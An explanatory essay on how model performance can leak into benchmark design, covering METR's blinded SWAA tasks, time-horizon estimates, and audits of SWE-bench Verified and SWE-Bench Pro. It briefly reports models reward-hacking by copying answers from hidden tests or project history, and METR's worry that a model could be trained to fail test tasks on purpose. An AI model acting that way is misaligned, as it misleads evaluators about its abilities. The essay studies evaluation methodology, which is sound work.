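# Blinding benchmark authors to model performance, and whether it prevents bias

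## Where model results can enter the making of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions or assignments that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each one, together with its scoring rule, is called an item or, interchangeably, a task. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, forecasters extrapolate them, and many developers have committed to choosing safety measures based on the results of such tests.

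People who write benchmark items can usually watch models attempt them. They may make a draft harder after a model solves it in seconds, or rewrite the instructions after a model fails because they suspect the wording was unclear. Both reactions are often sensible, but they let the performance of particular models shape the benchmark that will later measure those models. Blinding task authors guards against this by having them write items without seeing any model attempt them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, wrote one suite of short software tasks this way.

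Blinding applies to the writing of a task, but many other people handle the task before it counts towards a published score. *BetterBench* (2024), a framework for assessing benchmarks, divides a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. Most of the points where model results can enter are in implementation and maintenance.

### One task from idea to published score

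A benchmark task might involve a payroll script that pays the wrong wages to staff whose night shift spans the change to summer time. The person or model taking the test gets the script and a folder of shift records and has to fix the fault. The attempt passes if the repaired script calculates every wage correctly for a hidden set of test shifts.

The author starts by choosing the bug and writing the instructions. If she runs a model while drafting, she can add a second bug once the model has found the first, or move the company to a country whose clock rules the model gets wrong. She is then using an adversary model, meaning a model whose failures the author uses to decide which items to write or keep. A blinded author has to judge difficulty from her own experience and her colleagues' opinions.

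Model results can also enter through trial runs, in which an engineer tries a model on the draft to check that the files load and the hidden tests start. The model needs a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Reading the record of a failed run, the engineer notices that the tests reject any wage with a comma in it. She should fix this defect, but she looks for defects after failures and seldom after passes, so a scoring rule that is too lenient can survive. She also finds only the defects that this particular model happened to hit.

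The next step is human testing, in which people called baseliners attempt the task so that the organisers can record whether they succeed and how long they take. METR's baseliners for longer tasks were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Suppose four of them try the payroll task. Three succeed, in 25, 40 and 64 minutes, and one gives up. Kwa and colleagues would exclude the failed attempt and take the geometric mean of the other three times, which is the cube root of 25 × 40 × 64, or 40 minutes.

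When no baseliner has a usable time for a task, a researcher must estimate one, and a researcher who has seen models complete the task easily could well guess low. Estimates are common among long tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised version of the suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had measured human times. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks with far longer estimated times than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

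The organisers then decide whether to include the payroll task. They can base the decision on its subject, on how the baseliners did, or on how models did. One way to use model results is a panel filter, a rule that drops an item when at least a set number of models in a group solve it. This rule creates an own-vote penalty, which is the score a model loses because its own answers helped determine which items were kept. To measure the penalty, the organisers need a held-out model, one that was not used to build the benchmark. This check is weaker if the held-out model is from the same model line as a panel member, meaning the same developer's series or a common base model, because the two may fail on the same items.

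Before the real test, engineers do elicitation, which is work on prompts, tools or training meant to bring out a model's best performance. This work requires them to look at model results constantly. If they practise on the payroll task, they will eventually add "check for clock changes" to the prompt, and the task will stop measuring whether the model checks for them without being told to. The usual remedy is to split the tasks into a development set, used to improve prompts and scaffolds, and a test set, used only for the final score.

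METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff score a model. They choose a scaffold on a small development set, then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. They check whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. They also search for reward hacks, runs that reach a passing score by a trick. In the payroll task, a model might find the hidden tests and copy the expected wages out of them. Software and people flag suspicious runs, several reviewers examine them, and some scores change. Nobody could do these checks without seeing how the model performed. Staff sometimes also have to fix tasks between runs, so a model's behaviour can alter the test even at this late stage.

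Developers continue to repair benchmarks after publication. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks from its original 170, updated 53 and added 73. Most of the removals and updates addressed confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. Model results also influence which tasks METR looks for next. It wants harder ones because the newest models can do nearly everything in the suite. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends version control so that nobody compares scores from before and after a repair.

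Once the payroll task is public, any developer can run a model on it, study the failures and train accordingly, or accidentally collect the solution in a large scrape of the web. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private.

### How passes and failures become a time horizon

Many benchmarks report the percentage of items solved. METR reports a time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that its statistical model predicts an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and the AI usually finishes sooner than a person would.

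Kwa and colleagues obtain the horizon by fitting this curve to a model's results:

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

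A model with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 should pass the payroll task (t = 40 minutes) in about three runs out of four, because log 120 − log 40 is about 1.10, using natural logarithms, and σ(1.10) is about 0.75. Its chance falls to 20% on an eight-hour task. It would succeed 80% of the time on a 30-minute task.

In practice, the analysts start with the pass rates and the human times and search for the h and β that fit best. They give each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that twenty variations on payroll can't dominate the result.

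Time horizons are measured in human time, so errors in the human baselines carry over to the horizons. If every baseline time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, but the order of the models would not change. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

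### Three different harms

"Benchmark bias" can mean at least three things. Models in general may score higher or lower than they would on a fair sample of the work the benchmark is meant to represent. A weaker model may rank above a stronger one. Or models may appear closer to human performance, or further from it, than they are.

These can differ. Suppose that Model A scores 80%, Model B 60% and baseliners 90% on a fair version of the payroll task. The task stands in for a whole benchmark built the same way, and all the figures here and below are invented.

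| What somebody does after seeing model runs | Model A | Model B | Baseliners | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fair version alone | 80% | 60% | 90% | Nothing |
| Adds a second bug because the models found the first one easily | 60% | 40% | 70% | Level |
| Switches to an equally hard clock rule that Model A handles badly | 60% | 80% | 90% | Ranking |
| Adds a missing fact to the models' prompt but not to the baseliners' instructions | 80% | 60% | 65% | Human comparison |

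The second bug lowers everyone's score by 20 points, so the order and the gaps stay the same. (It would distort a time horizon less, because the baseliners would also take longer and the task would count as a longer one.) Switching the clock rule leaves the best score at 80% and the average at 70%, so a reader can still tell how far the best AI is from people, but would pick the wrong model when choosing between the two. In the last row, the engineer has fixed a real flaw for the models but not for the people, and Model A now appears to beat professionals.

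Real cases rarely separate these effects as cleanly as the table does. Dropping every item that current models solve both lowers the level and widens the gap to humans, which is why Kwa and colleagues object to benchmarks selected adversarially against models. Still, something like the table's separation appeared when METR revised its suite. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, yet the seven models for which METR lists both old and new estimates kept the same order. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise. The shifts don't measure the effect of looking at model results, but they give an idea of how far the level can move when the tasks change.

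Rankings are not always so stable. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked some 55 models on every possible combination of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. Across the 70 combinations of four tasks, six different models came first. An organiser who could see the results while choosing the tasks would have had ample opportunity to favour a particular model, deliberately or not.

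A few tasks can also raise the result of a single model. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated its horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which it did unusually well. METR also identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

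*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, examines errors in the human baselines. It found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, but this remains untested.

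How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the benchmark result. Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would reach a horizon of one working month if the early 2025 trend continued. Halving every horizon delayed that date by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years. A forecaster can therefore tolerate an error in the level of the horizons that would badly mislead someone asking whether today's model can replace a contractor on a given job.

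Blinding the author removes one way that models can influence the test that measures them. Models can still influence it through the engineer in the trial runs, the organiser who applies the filter and the developer who reads the released task. Which of the three harms does blinding authors prevent, and which need other safeguards?

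## Writing tasks before any model has tried them

METR's blinded suite is Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a set of tasks that take people a few seconds each. METR wrote it for its March 2025 study because its two existing collections were too hard for old models. The main one, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and its shortest tasks take a person about a minute. The other, RE-Bench, has seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. Models from before 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, failed everything longer than a minute, so METR could not calculate a time horizon for them from these collections alone.

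Without older models, METR had too short a trend to forecast from. Megan Kinniment of METR explained in a comment on the LessWrong post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) that an early version of METR's graph covered only models released within six months of one another. Extending its line by a year gave a 95% confidence interval of 30 minutes to 2 years for the time horizon. METR built SWAA so that it could add older models.

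### What METR wrote, and why it kept models away

Each SWAA task represents one small step in a programmer's work. Kwa and colleagues describe five families of tasks. Three are multiple-choice questions about which file has a certain property, which team should look into an alert, and what to do about a request. In the fourth, the model fills in a single missing word of code. The fifth is simple arithmetic, sometimes posed as a word problem about software.

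One item is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe. David Rein of METR says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that GPT-2 gets it right. GPT-2 does little more than continue text, so it can't work through a task on a computer as later models do, but a tester can compare the probabilities it assigns to the four answers.

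METR produced 71 of these tasks without running any model on them. It cut the set to 66 after human testing and developed the models' prompt on separate tasks.

Kwa and colleagues wanted to avoid a bias they saw in many other benchmarks, whose makers pick tasks that are harder for current models than for people. In a trend that covers several years, the effect of selecting tasks by model performance depends on which model the authors test against. If they had tried every draft task on GPT-2 and kept only the ones it failed, its horizon would have dropped to almost nothing, and the improvement in later models would have looked too large. If they had thrown out its failures instead, so that the weakest model could do something, its horizon would have been too long and the measured growth since then too slow. Authors who never see GPT-2's answers can't select individual tasks by whether it passed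 or failed them.

### How much the authors still knew

Blinding can be more or less strict. In the weakest form, authors don't see models' attempts at the items they are writing. A stricter form also hides overall scores, both on the new suite and on similar ones. The strictest form would require authors who don't know which tasks are hard for models, and it would be difficult to find competent people who qualify.

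Overall scores alone can show an author which tasks are hard for a model. Suppose she has 100 tasks, replaces ten of them, and learns that the best model's total has dropped from 62 to 55. She can tell without reading any answers that the new tasks are harder for that model than the ones they replaced, and she can write more like them. After a few rounds of this, she is selecting against the model almost as effectively as if she had read its answers.

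General knowledge about models can have a similar effect. One of METR's three-second questions asks which of run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script. A person would take only slightly longer to count the letter "s" in "assess_sessions.sh", but language models process text in chunks bigger than letters, and for years they were notoriously bad at counting letters. The two questions would be close together on METR's time scale, so an author could make a model look strong or weak by choosing between them, without running it.

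SWAA's authors met only the weakest grade of blinding. Before they started, METR had measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months. Rein told AXRP that his colleague Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, using that year's models, and that the team then asked whether the trend extended backwards. The authors therefore knew that the older models' results would be compared with an existing trend line. This doesn't show that they wrote tasks to fit the line, but hiding the models' attempts from them could not rule it out.

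Kwa and colleagues also concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds because they wanted to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR's curve predicts a model's success on a task from how long the task takes humans, so adding more five-second tasks gives a more precise estimate of how often GPT-2 passes them. This biases the estimate only if the author also favours five-second tasks that GPT-2 passes or ones that it fails.

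The choice left METR with few tasks whose lengths fall between those of the two suites, because most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. METR therefore cannot measure horizons well in that range. Success rates also jump at the boundary, perhaps because models find answering a question easier than operating a computer, or because people wrote and chose the two sets of tasks differently.

Random guessing gets a quarter of the four-option questions right, and METR's curve doesn't account for this. Kwa and colleagues judge that this has no meaningful effect on their results and changes the horizons of only GPT-2 and GPT-3, but those are two of the models METR built SWAA to measure.

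An AI model wrote many of the SWAA tasks, which limits the benchmark's blindness. Thomas Kwa listed this among SWAA's problems in a reply to abstractapplic, and identified the model as Anthropic's Claude. METR's description is still accurate, because nobody ran a model on the tasks to see how it did. But Claude was trained on much the same kind of text as the models under test, so it may phrase questions in ways that suit them. Recent Claude models probably gain little from this, because they would pass nearly all such short tasks anyway, but GPT-2 might gain more. Kwa defended SWAA by arguing that GPT-2 and GPT-3 are unlikely to have horizons ten times different on another benchmark. That seems reasonable, but smaller errors are still possible and would change the slope of the trend.

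### Writing tasks to suit models

METR had earlier invited outsiders to write longer tasks, and its instructions were nearly the opposite of blinding. In *Bounty*, a call for contributions that was already out of date by March 2024, METR asked for tasks that suit the strengths of language-model agents, meaning models that act through a scaffold. People should be able to complete most of the tasks by writing code, using the command line or working with text. The tasks should not be "weird or confusing in a way that might unfairly throw the model off", and they should not depend heavily on the quirks of current models. METR also wanted agents to get stuck in different places on different tasks. If every task required web browsing, one small improvement in browsing would look like a large improvement in general ability.

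These requests make sense given what METR wanted to learn. METR's *Desiderata*, a later version of the criteria, asked for tasks where success would be scary or failure would be comforting. If a model fails the payroll task from the previous section because it can't read photographs of the shift records, that failure shouldn't comfort anyone, because the same model might succeed with a text file. For a group trying to detect dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is a more serious error than overestimating it.

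An author who leaves out everything awkward for a model probably biases the benchmark in the models' favour, because doing so may also remove much of what makes real work hard. Kwa and colleagues checked HCAST and RE-Bench for 16 features of messy work, such as limited resources or a need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. A model's time horizon is therefore probably longer on these tasks than on ordinary office work.

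METR's rules for checking contributed tasks relied mainly on people. *Quality Assurance*, its guide for contributors, required most tasks to be tried by a skilled person who had not written the task and knew nothing about the solution beyond the instructions. This tester had to work with the same files and tools an agent would get.

METR's rules did not guarantee even the weakest grade of blindness. METR encouraged testers to use AI to finish faster, as long as they recorded which tools they used. A tester who watches a chatbot do half the job learns how hard the task is for models, and may well tell the author. METR also suggested that authors confirm that a current model, such as GPT-4, had not memorised the task.

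Authors can match a benchmark to current models without meaning to. METR used a separate group of tasks to measure how much elicitation improves a model. In its guide to autonomy evaluations, it warns that it may have tailored the difficulty of these tasks too closely to the best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the improvement. Better prompting helps most on tasks that a model can almost do, and a suite tailored this way would contain many of them.

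The bounty also created a bias unrelated to models. METR offered a base price of three times the estimated cost of having a person do the task, so a ten-hour task at $100 an hour would earn $3,000. The HCAST contributor abstractapplic had to recruit a tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor was confident that both had been honest, but was uneasy about the incentive. In METR's data, the easy version of the contributor's task took 18 hours and the hard version took 10. Exaggerated human times would lengthen the measured time horizon of any model that passes the tasks, however carefully METR blinded the authors.

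### What a blind author misses

Writing a task without testing it on a model also means giving up a very good way to find its faults. METR gave contributors a long list of reasons why an agent might unexpectedly pass or fail. The scoring function might reject a correct answer in the wrong format, or the instructions might have two meanings. A human tester has a fair chance of catching these. But a person at an ordinary computer could finish the task without noticing that a website would block the agent for connecting from a data centre, that a program requires keystrokes the scaffold can't send, or that the model has memorised the solution.

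Human testers are also unlikely to look for every shortcut. One example is SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped it in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The original setup moved the code back to an earlier version but left the later history where the agent could read it. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes removing the history and blocking access to GitHub, which hosts the projects, but warns that more capable models may find other ways around these measures.

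Blinding was easy for SWAA because its tasks are small. Two people can read a question about four file names and agree on the answer in less than a minute. An eight-hour task may have thousands of lines of code, several acceptable solutions and a scoring program with bugs. Human testing is so expensive that these tasks often get the least checking, although they need it most. For tasks that take too long to test in full, METR accepted a shorter check in which the tester reads the instructions, looks through the files, describes an approach and can get hints or partial solutions.

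Benchmark makers also cannot simply tolerate the faults that remain. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would level off at 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

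### Repairing tasks after models have run

Most benchmark makers therefore repair tasks after seeing models attempt them. METR did so in Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision that removed 15 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. The added tasks were HCAST tasks that had passed METR's quality checks since the first study. Only 102 of the resulting 228 tasks were unchanged.

The estimates moved a good deal, though the models were the same ones.

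| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the trend became steeper. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, which means growth of about 6.9 times a year instead of 4.6. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, cited the revision as confirmation that progress had sped up in 2024. Progress may have sped up, but the revision was weak evidence of it, because much of the change came from measuring mostly the same models with different tasks. Two months later the figures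 changed again. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, which would make the trend a little shallower.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the January shift came from the repairs and how much from the added tasks. Either could produce the pattern in the table. If METR corrected a scoring function that rejected good solutions, GPT-5 would gain more than GPT-4, which seldom produced a good solution. GPT-5 would also gain more if the new tasks happened to be hard for GPT-4 and easy for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it added them without rigid selection criteria. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes only a small share of the shift to this.

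METR could separate the effects by calculating each model's horizon on the 102 unchanged tasks, then recalculating it after adding the repaired tasks, and again after adding the new ones. The first step would also show how much the horizons vary between runs when the tasks stay the same.

### Checking only one kind of result

Repairs can introduce bias even when every one of them is correct. It depends on where the reviewers look.

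In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model solves 60. The scoring program wrongly rejects 6 of its correct solutions and wrongly accepts 6 incorrect ones. The errors cancel, so the model still gets the correct score of 60%. Reviewers then check some of the results and fix every error they find.

| Results the reviewers check | Errors they fix | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% |
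| The 40 failures | 6 wrongly rejected solutions | 66% |
| The 60 passes | 6 wrongly accepted solutions | 54% |
| All 100 | All 12 | 60% |

Reviewers who check only failures improve six tasks but make the total less accurate. Reviewers who check only passes, because they suspect cheating, make the total wrong in the other direction. In practice they would probably check only the most suspicious passes and find some of the six, which would put the score between 54% and 60%.

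Reviewing only one model's failures can also distort rankings. Suppose a second model is equally good and also scores 60%, but the program wrongly rejects its solutions on six other tasks. If the reviewers study only the first model's failures, the first model's score rises to 66% while the second's stays at 60%, even though the models are equally good.

OpenAI did a large check of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. In each problem, a model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature, changes the code, and passes if the change satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI had already screened the problems in 2024, when it had three software engineers examine each of 1,699 candidates and kept 500.

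By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

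In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem concerned a tool that draws diagrams of programs. Its tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. The original fix for one mathematics problem dealt with three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

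This is strong evidence for letting model results guide repairs. Three engineers had reviewed each problem and still let through at least 82 faulty ones out of 500, which OpenAI found by checking problems that o3 often failed. But the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. Overly strict tests are concentrated among the problems o3 often failed, while tests that accept bad solutions would tend to be among those it passed.

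A model that scores 80.9% has solved about 404 of the 500 problems. If all 82 faulty problems were among its failures, a one-sided repair that deleted them would raise its score to about 97%. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because models sometimes pass problems like these. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Such a pass needs as much investigation as any failure. OpenAI chose not to repair the benchmark and stopped reporting scores on it.

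When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it had recommended, it looked for tests that were too strict and tests that were too lenient, and found both. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of software engineers judged 249 to be. The engineers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

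The engineers saw only the tasks the filter selected, so faults it couldn't detect could remain among the other 445. One way to avoid this is to check every task. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports one person's audit of the entire set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range is lower than OpenAI's 27 to 34%, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI also counted tests that were too easy to pass.

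### Repairing tasks while staying partly blind

Reviewers can judge a fault found in a model run without knowing which model the repair would help. The engineer who found the comma fault in the payroll tests could send a colleague the task and ask whether a wage with a comma in it should pass. The colleague would decide from the instructions and the tests, without learning which model wrote the comma or what it scored. If the engineer instead reported that the company's favourite model had failed unfairly, the colleague would find it harder to say no.

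OpenAI did something similar in its SWE-Bench Pro audit, where engineers formed an opinion of each task from the description, tests and reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis or the record of a model's attempt. The blinding was partial because they could change their minds afterwards, but a model's plausible-looking answer could not influence their first reading of the task.

Hiding the model's name doesn't help if all the complaints come from failures, so reviewers need to sample both passes and failures. In the 100-task example, they might check 20 of the 60 passes and find 2 wrongly accepted, then check 20 of the 40 failures and find 3 wrongly rejected. Scaled up, that makes 6 errors of each kind, which cancel out, so the reviewers would correctly leave the score at 60%. Real samples would seldom balance so exactly, and 20 checks would give only a rough estimate. But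 the estimate would not be biased in either direction, and the reviewers could make it for every model in the comparison.

Benchmark authors can find some scoring faults without running a model. METR let contributors skip the full human trial for tasks with prior evidence of being fair, such as an author's old homework assignment, if they submitted several solutions of their own and confirmed that each received the right score. Ideally these included a wrong solution, a partly correct one and the best one available. A second correct solution, written by somebody who hasn't seen the first, would be worth adding. That person would probably not have called the function "get_annotation", so the overly strict test would have rejected a correct solution before any model tried the task.

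After a repair, both models and people may need to try the task again. Of the 53 tasks that METR updated, 27 got a new definition but kept their old human completion time. That is fine if METR only corrected the scoring. If it made confusing instructions clearer, people would probably finish faster than the recorded time, and a model that passes the clearer version would get credit for a longer task than the one it completed.

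Reviewers can't do all of this blind. Somebody has to read what the model did to discover that it copied its answer from a project's history. But once that person has described the loophole, a colleague who doesn't know which model used it can decide how to close it. The organisers then need to rerun the older models as well, or those models' scores will still include points from a loophole that newer models can't use.

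## Developing prompts and agents on separate tasks

Blinding task authors does not stop anyone from fitting a prompt to the finished tasks. If an engineer tries several prompts on the test items and reports the best result, part of that result is luck, so the score is too high even though the items have not changed.

### Choosing the best of 20 prompts

Imagine that the engineer has 20 equally good prompts, and that with any of them the model has a 50% chance of solving an item. She tries each prompt once on 66 items, the size of METR's SWAA suite. Chance alone will scatter the scores around 50%, with a standard error of

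√(0.5 × 0.5 / 66) ≈ 0.062

or about 6.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best prompt therefore looks about 11.5 points too good, and the engineer reports 61.5% for a model that would get 50% on new items.

The bias depends more on the number of items than on the number of prompts:

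| Equally good prompts tried | Average bias with 66 items | Average bias with 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 11.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 15.4 points | 5.6 points |

The real bias is usually smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same items. If the 66 items are easy for this model, all 20 scores rise together, which gives no prompt an advantage. When the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, it would be 5.7 points instead of 11.5.

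The 61.5% is still correct for those 66 items, since the winning prompt got about 41 of them right. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from a wider measure of performance. The engineer mistakenly treats the 61.5% as an estimate of that wider measure.

This can also distort rankings and time horizons. If she tries 20 prompts on one model and a single prompt on an equally good rival, the first model will seem 11.5 points ahead. For tasks close to a model's horizon, with β = 1 in METR's formula, a rise in success rate from 50% to 61.5% makes the horizon about 60% longer.

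A separate development set removes the bias. The engineer compares the 20 prompts on other items, where the winner's score is again about 11.5 points too high, and then runs only that prompt on the 66 test items. Those items played no part in the choice, so the winner's luck does not carry over, and the prompt's expected test score is 50%. That score is still uncertain by about 6 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. If some prompts really are better than others, she will tend to pick a good one, and the test score will include the real improvement.

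But if she is disappointed by the test score, tries an equally good second prompt on the same items and reports the higher score, she reintroduces up to 3.5 points of bias.

### What METR did for its time horizons

Kwa and colleagues followed this procedure for SWAA. They used separate tasks to develop a few-shot prompt, which contains a few solved examples before the real question.

Developing prompts on separate tasks mattered most for the oldest models. GPT-2 got 40% of the SWAA tasks right and GPT-3 got 65%, while GPT-3.5 got 95% and every later model tested got at least 97%. A prompt that happened to suit these tasks could have raised the later models' scores only slightly, but it could have lengthened the time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and flattened the trend.

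For the longer tasks, METR developed its scaffolds on tasks outside HCAST. It spent two to three engineer-weeks each on OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then used the same scaffolding for the other models with minor changes at most. Using separate tasks keeps lucky scaffolding choices from inflating the test score, but it doesn't show how much the other models would have gained from the same work. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

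### METR's guidelines for handling failures

In March 2024 METR published example guidelines for evaluators who use a development set and a test set to estimate how dangerous a model could be. Under these guidelines, the score should reflect what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, not only what it can do when evaluators receive it. Someone who steals the model could fine-tune it, and users could find better prompts. A developer could also have trained it to fail the particular test tasks while leaving its abilities mostly intact.

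The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason step by step, use a command line and handle tasks that involve more text than it can take in at once.

Next, she runs the model on the development set, finds the main causes of failure, fixes them and repeats. METR sorts failures into three types and treats each differently on the test set. The payroll examples here are invented.

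| Type of failure | What defines it | Payroll example | What the evaluator does on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | It has little to do with ability, and one easy fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses because wages are private | Fixes the cause and reruns the task, patches the run and continues, or counts it as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands how a clock change affects a night shift | Leaves it as a failure |
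| Tradeoff | It has an easy fix here that might do harm on other tasks | The model checks every shift so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on the development set and leaves whatever remains |

She can move on to the test set once she has fixed every spurious failure in development and dealt with all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the top five is enough.

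METR gives some tests for recognising spurious failures that come from a model's habits. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to notice and correct the mistake, and the model should make it repeatedly and mostly in the same direction. For example, always assuming that a task is easier than it is counts as a bad habit, but a model that errs in both directions may just be bad at judging difficulty.

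On the test set, evaluators read every run that scored below the maximum and write down why it did. An outside reviewer can then use the transcripts (step-by-step records of the runs) to check that the evaluators had an acceptable reason for not fixing each remaining failure, such as having tried and failed to fix the same problem during development.

One of METR's warning signs is a development score well above the test score, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. This gap may mean that the evaluators fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks. METR suggests also trying a less closely fitted agent on the test set, because overfitting can lower the test score and make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

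METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are distinct or behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Fixing failures on the test set

Evaluators who fix spurious failures on the test set change the agent or its score after seeing test results, which a development set is meant to prevent. On a pass-or-fail task, these fixes can only raise the score, as happens when reviewers correct scoring errors only among the failures.

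Rerunning the failed tasks raises the score even if the evaluators have fixed nothing, although it may look stricter than counting those tasks as successes. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of ten failed tasks will pass about five of them on a second attempt. Evaluators who mistake bad luck for a spurious failure therefore give the model an extra try.

This makes it hard to interpret a small experiment in METR's 2024 report on GPT-4o. METR took failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, often just before submitting its answer. Staff made the model choose its action again until it produced one without this fault, then let it continue. The model succeeded in 4 of 10 runs. This suggests some failures were easy to overcome, but the result should be compared with how often the model would have passed on an ordinary second attempt. With only ten runs,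 the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

The guidelines are stricter about undeserved passes. Evaluators should alter and rerun a task because of an undeserved pass only if there is a clear bug or a new human trial shows the task is much easier than the original trial suggested. METR worried that someone who wanted a model to look safe could dismiss its successes as spurious. METR also treats a significant drop in score after exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming.

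This lopsidedness suits a test meant to catch dangerous models, but it makes the test a poor way to compare models or measure a trend, because models differ in how many of their failures an evaluator could call spurious.

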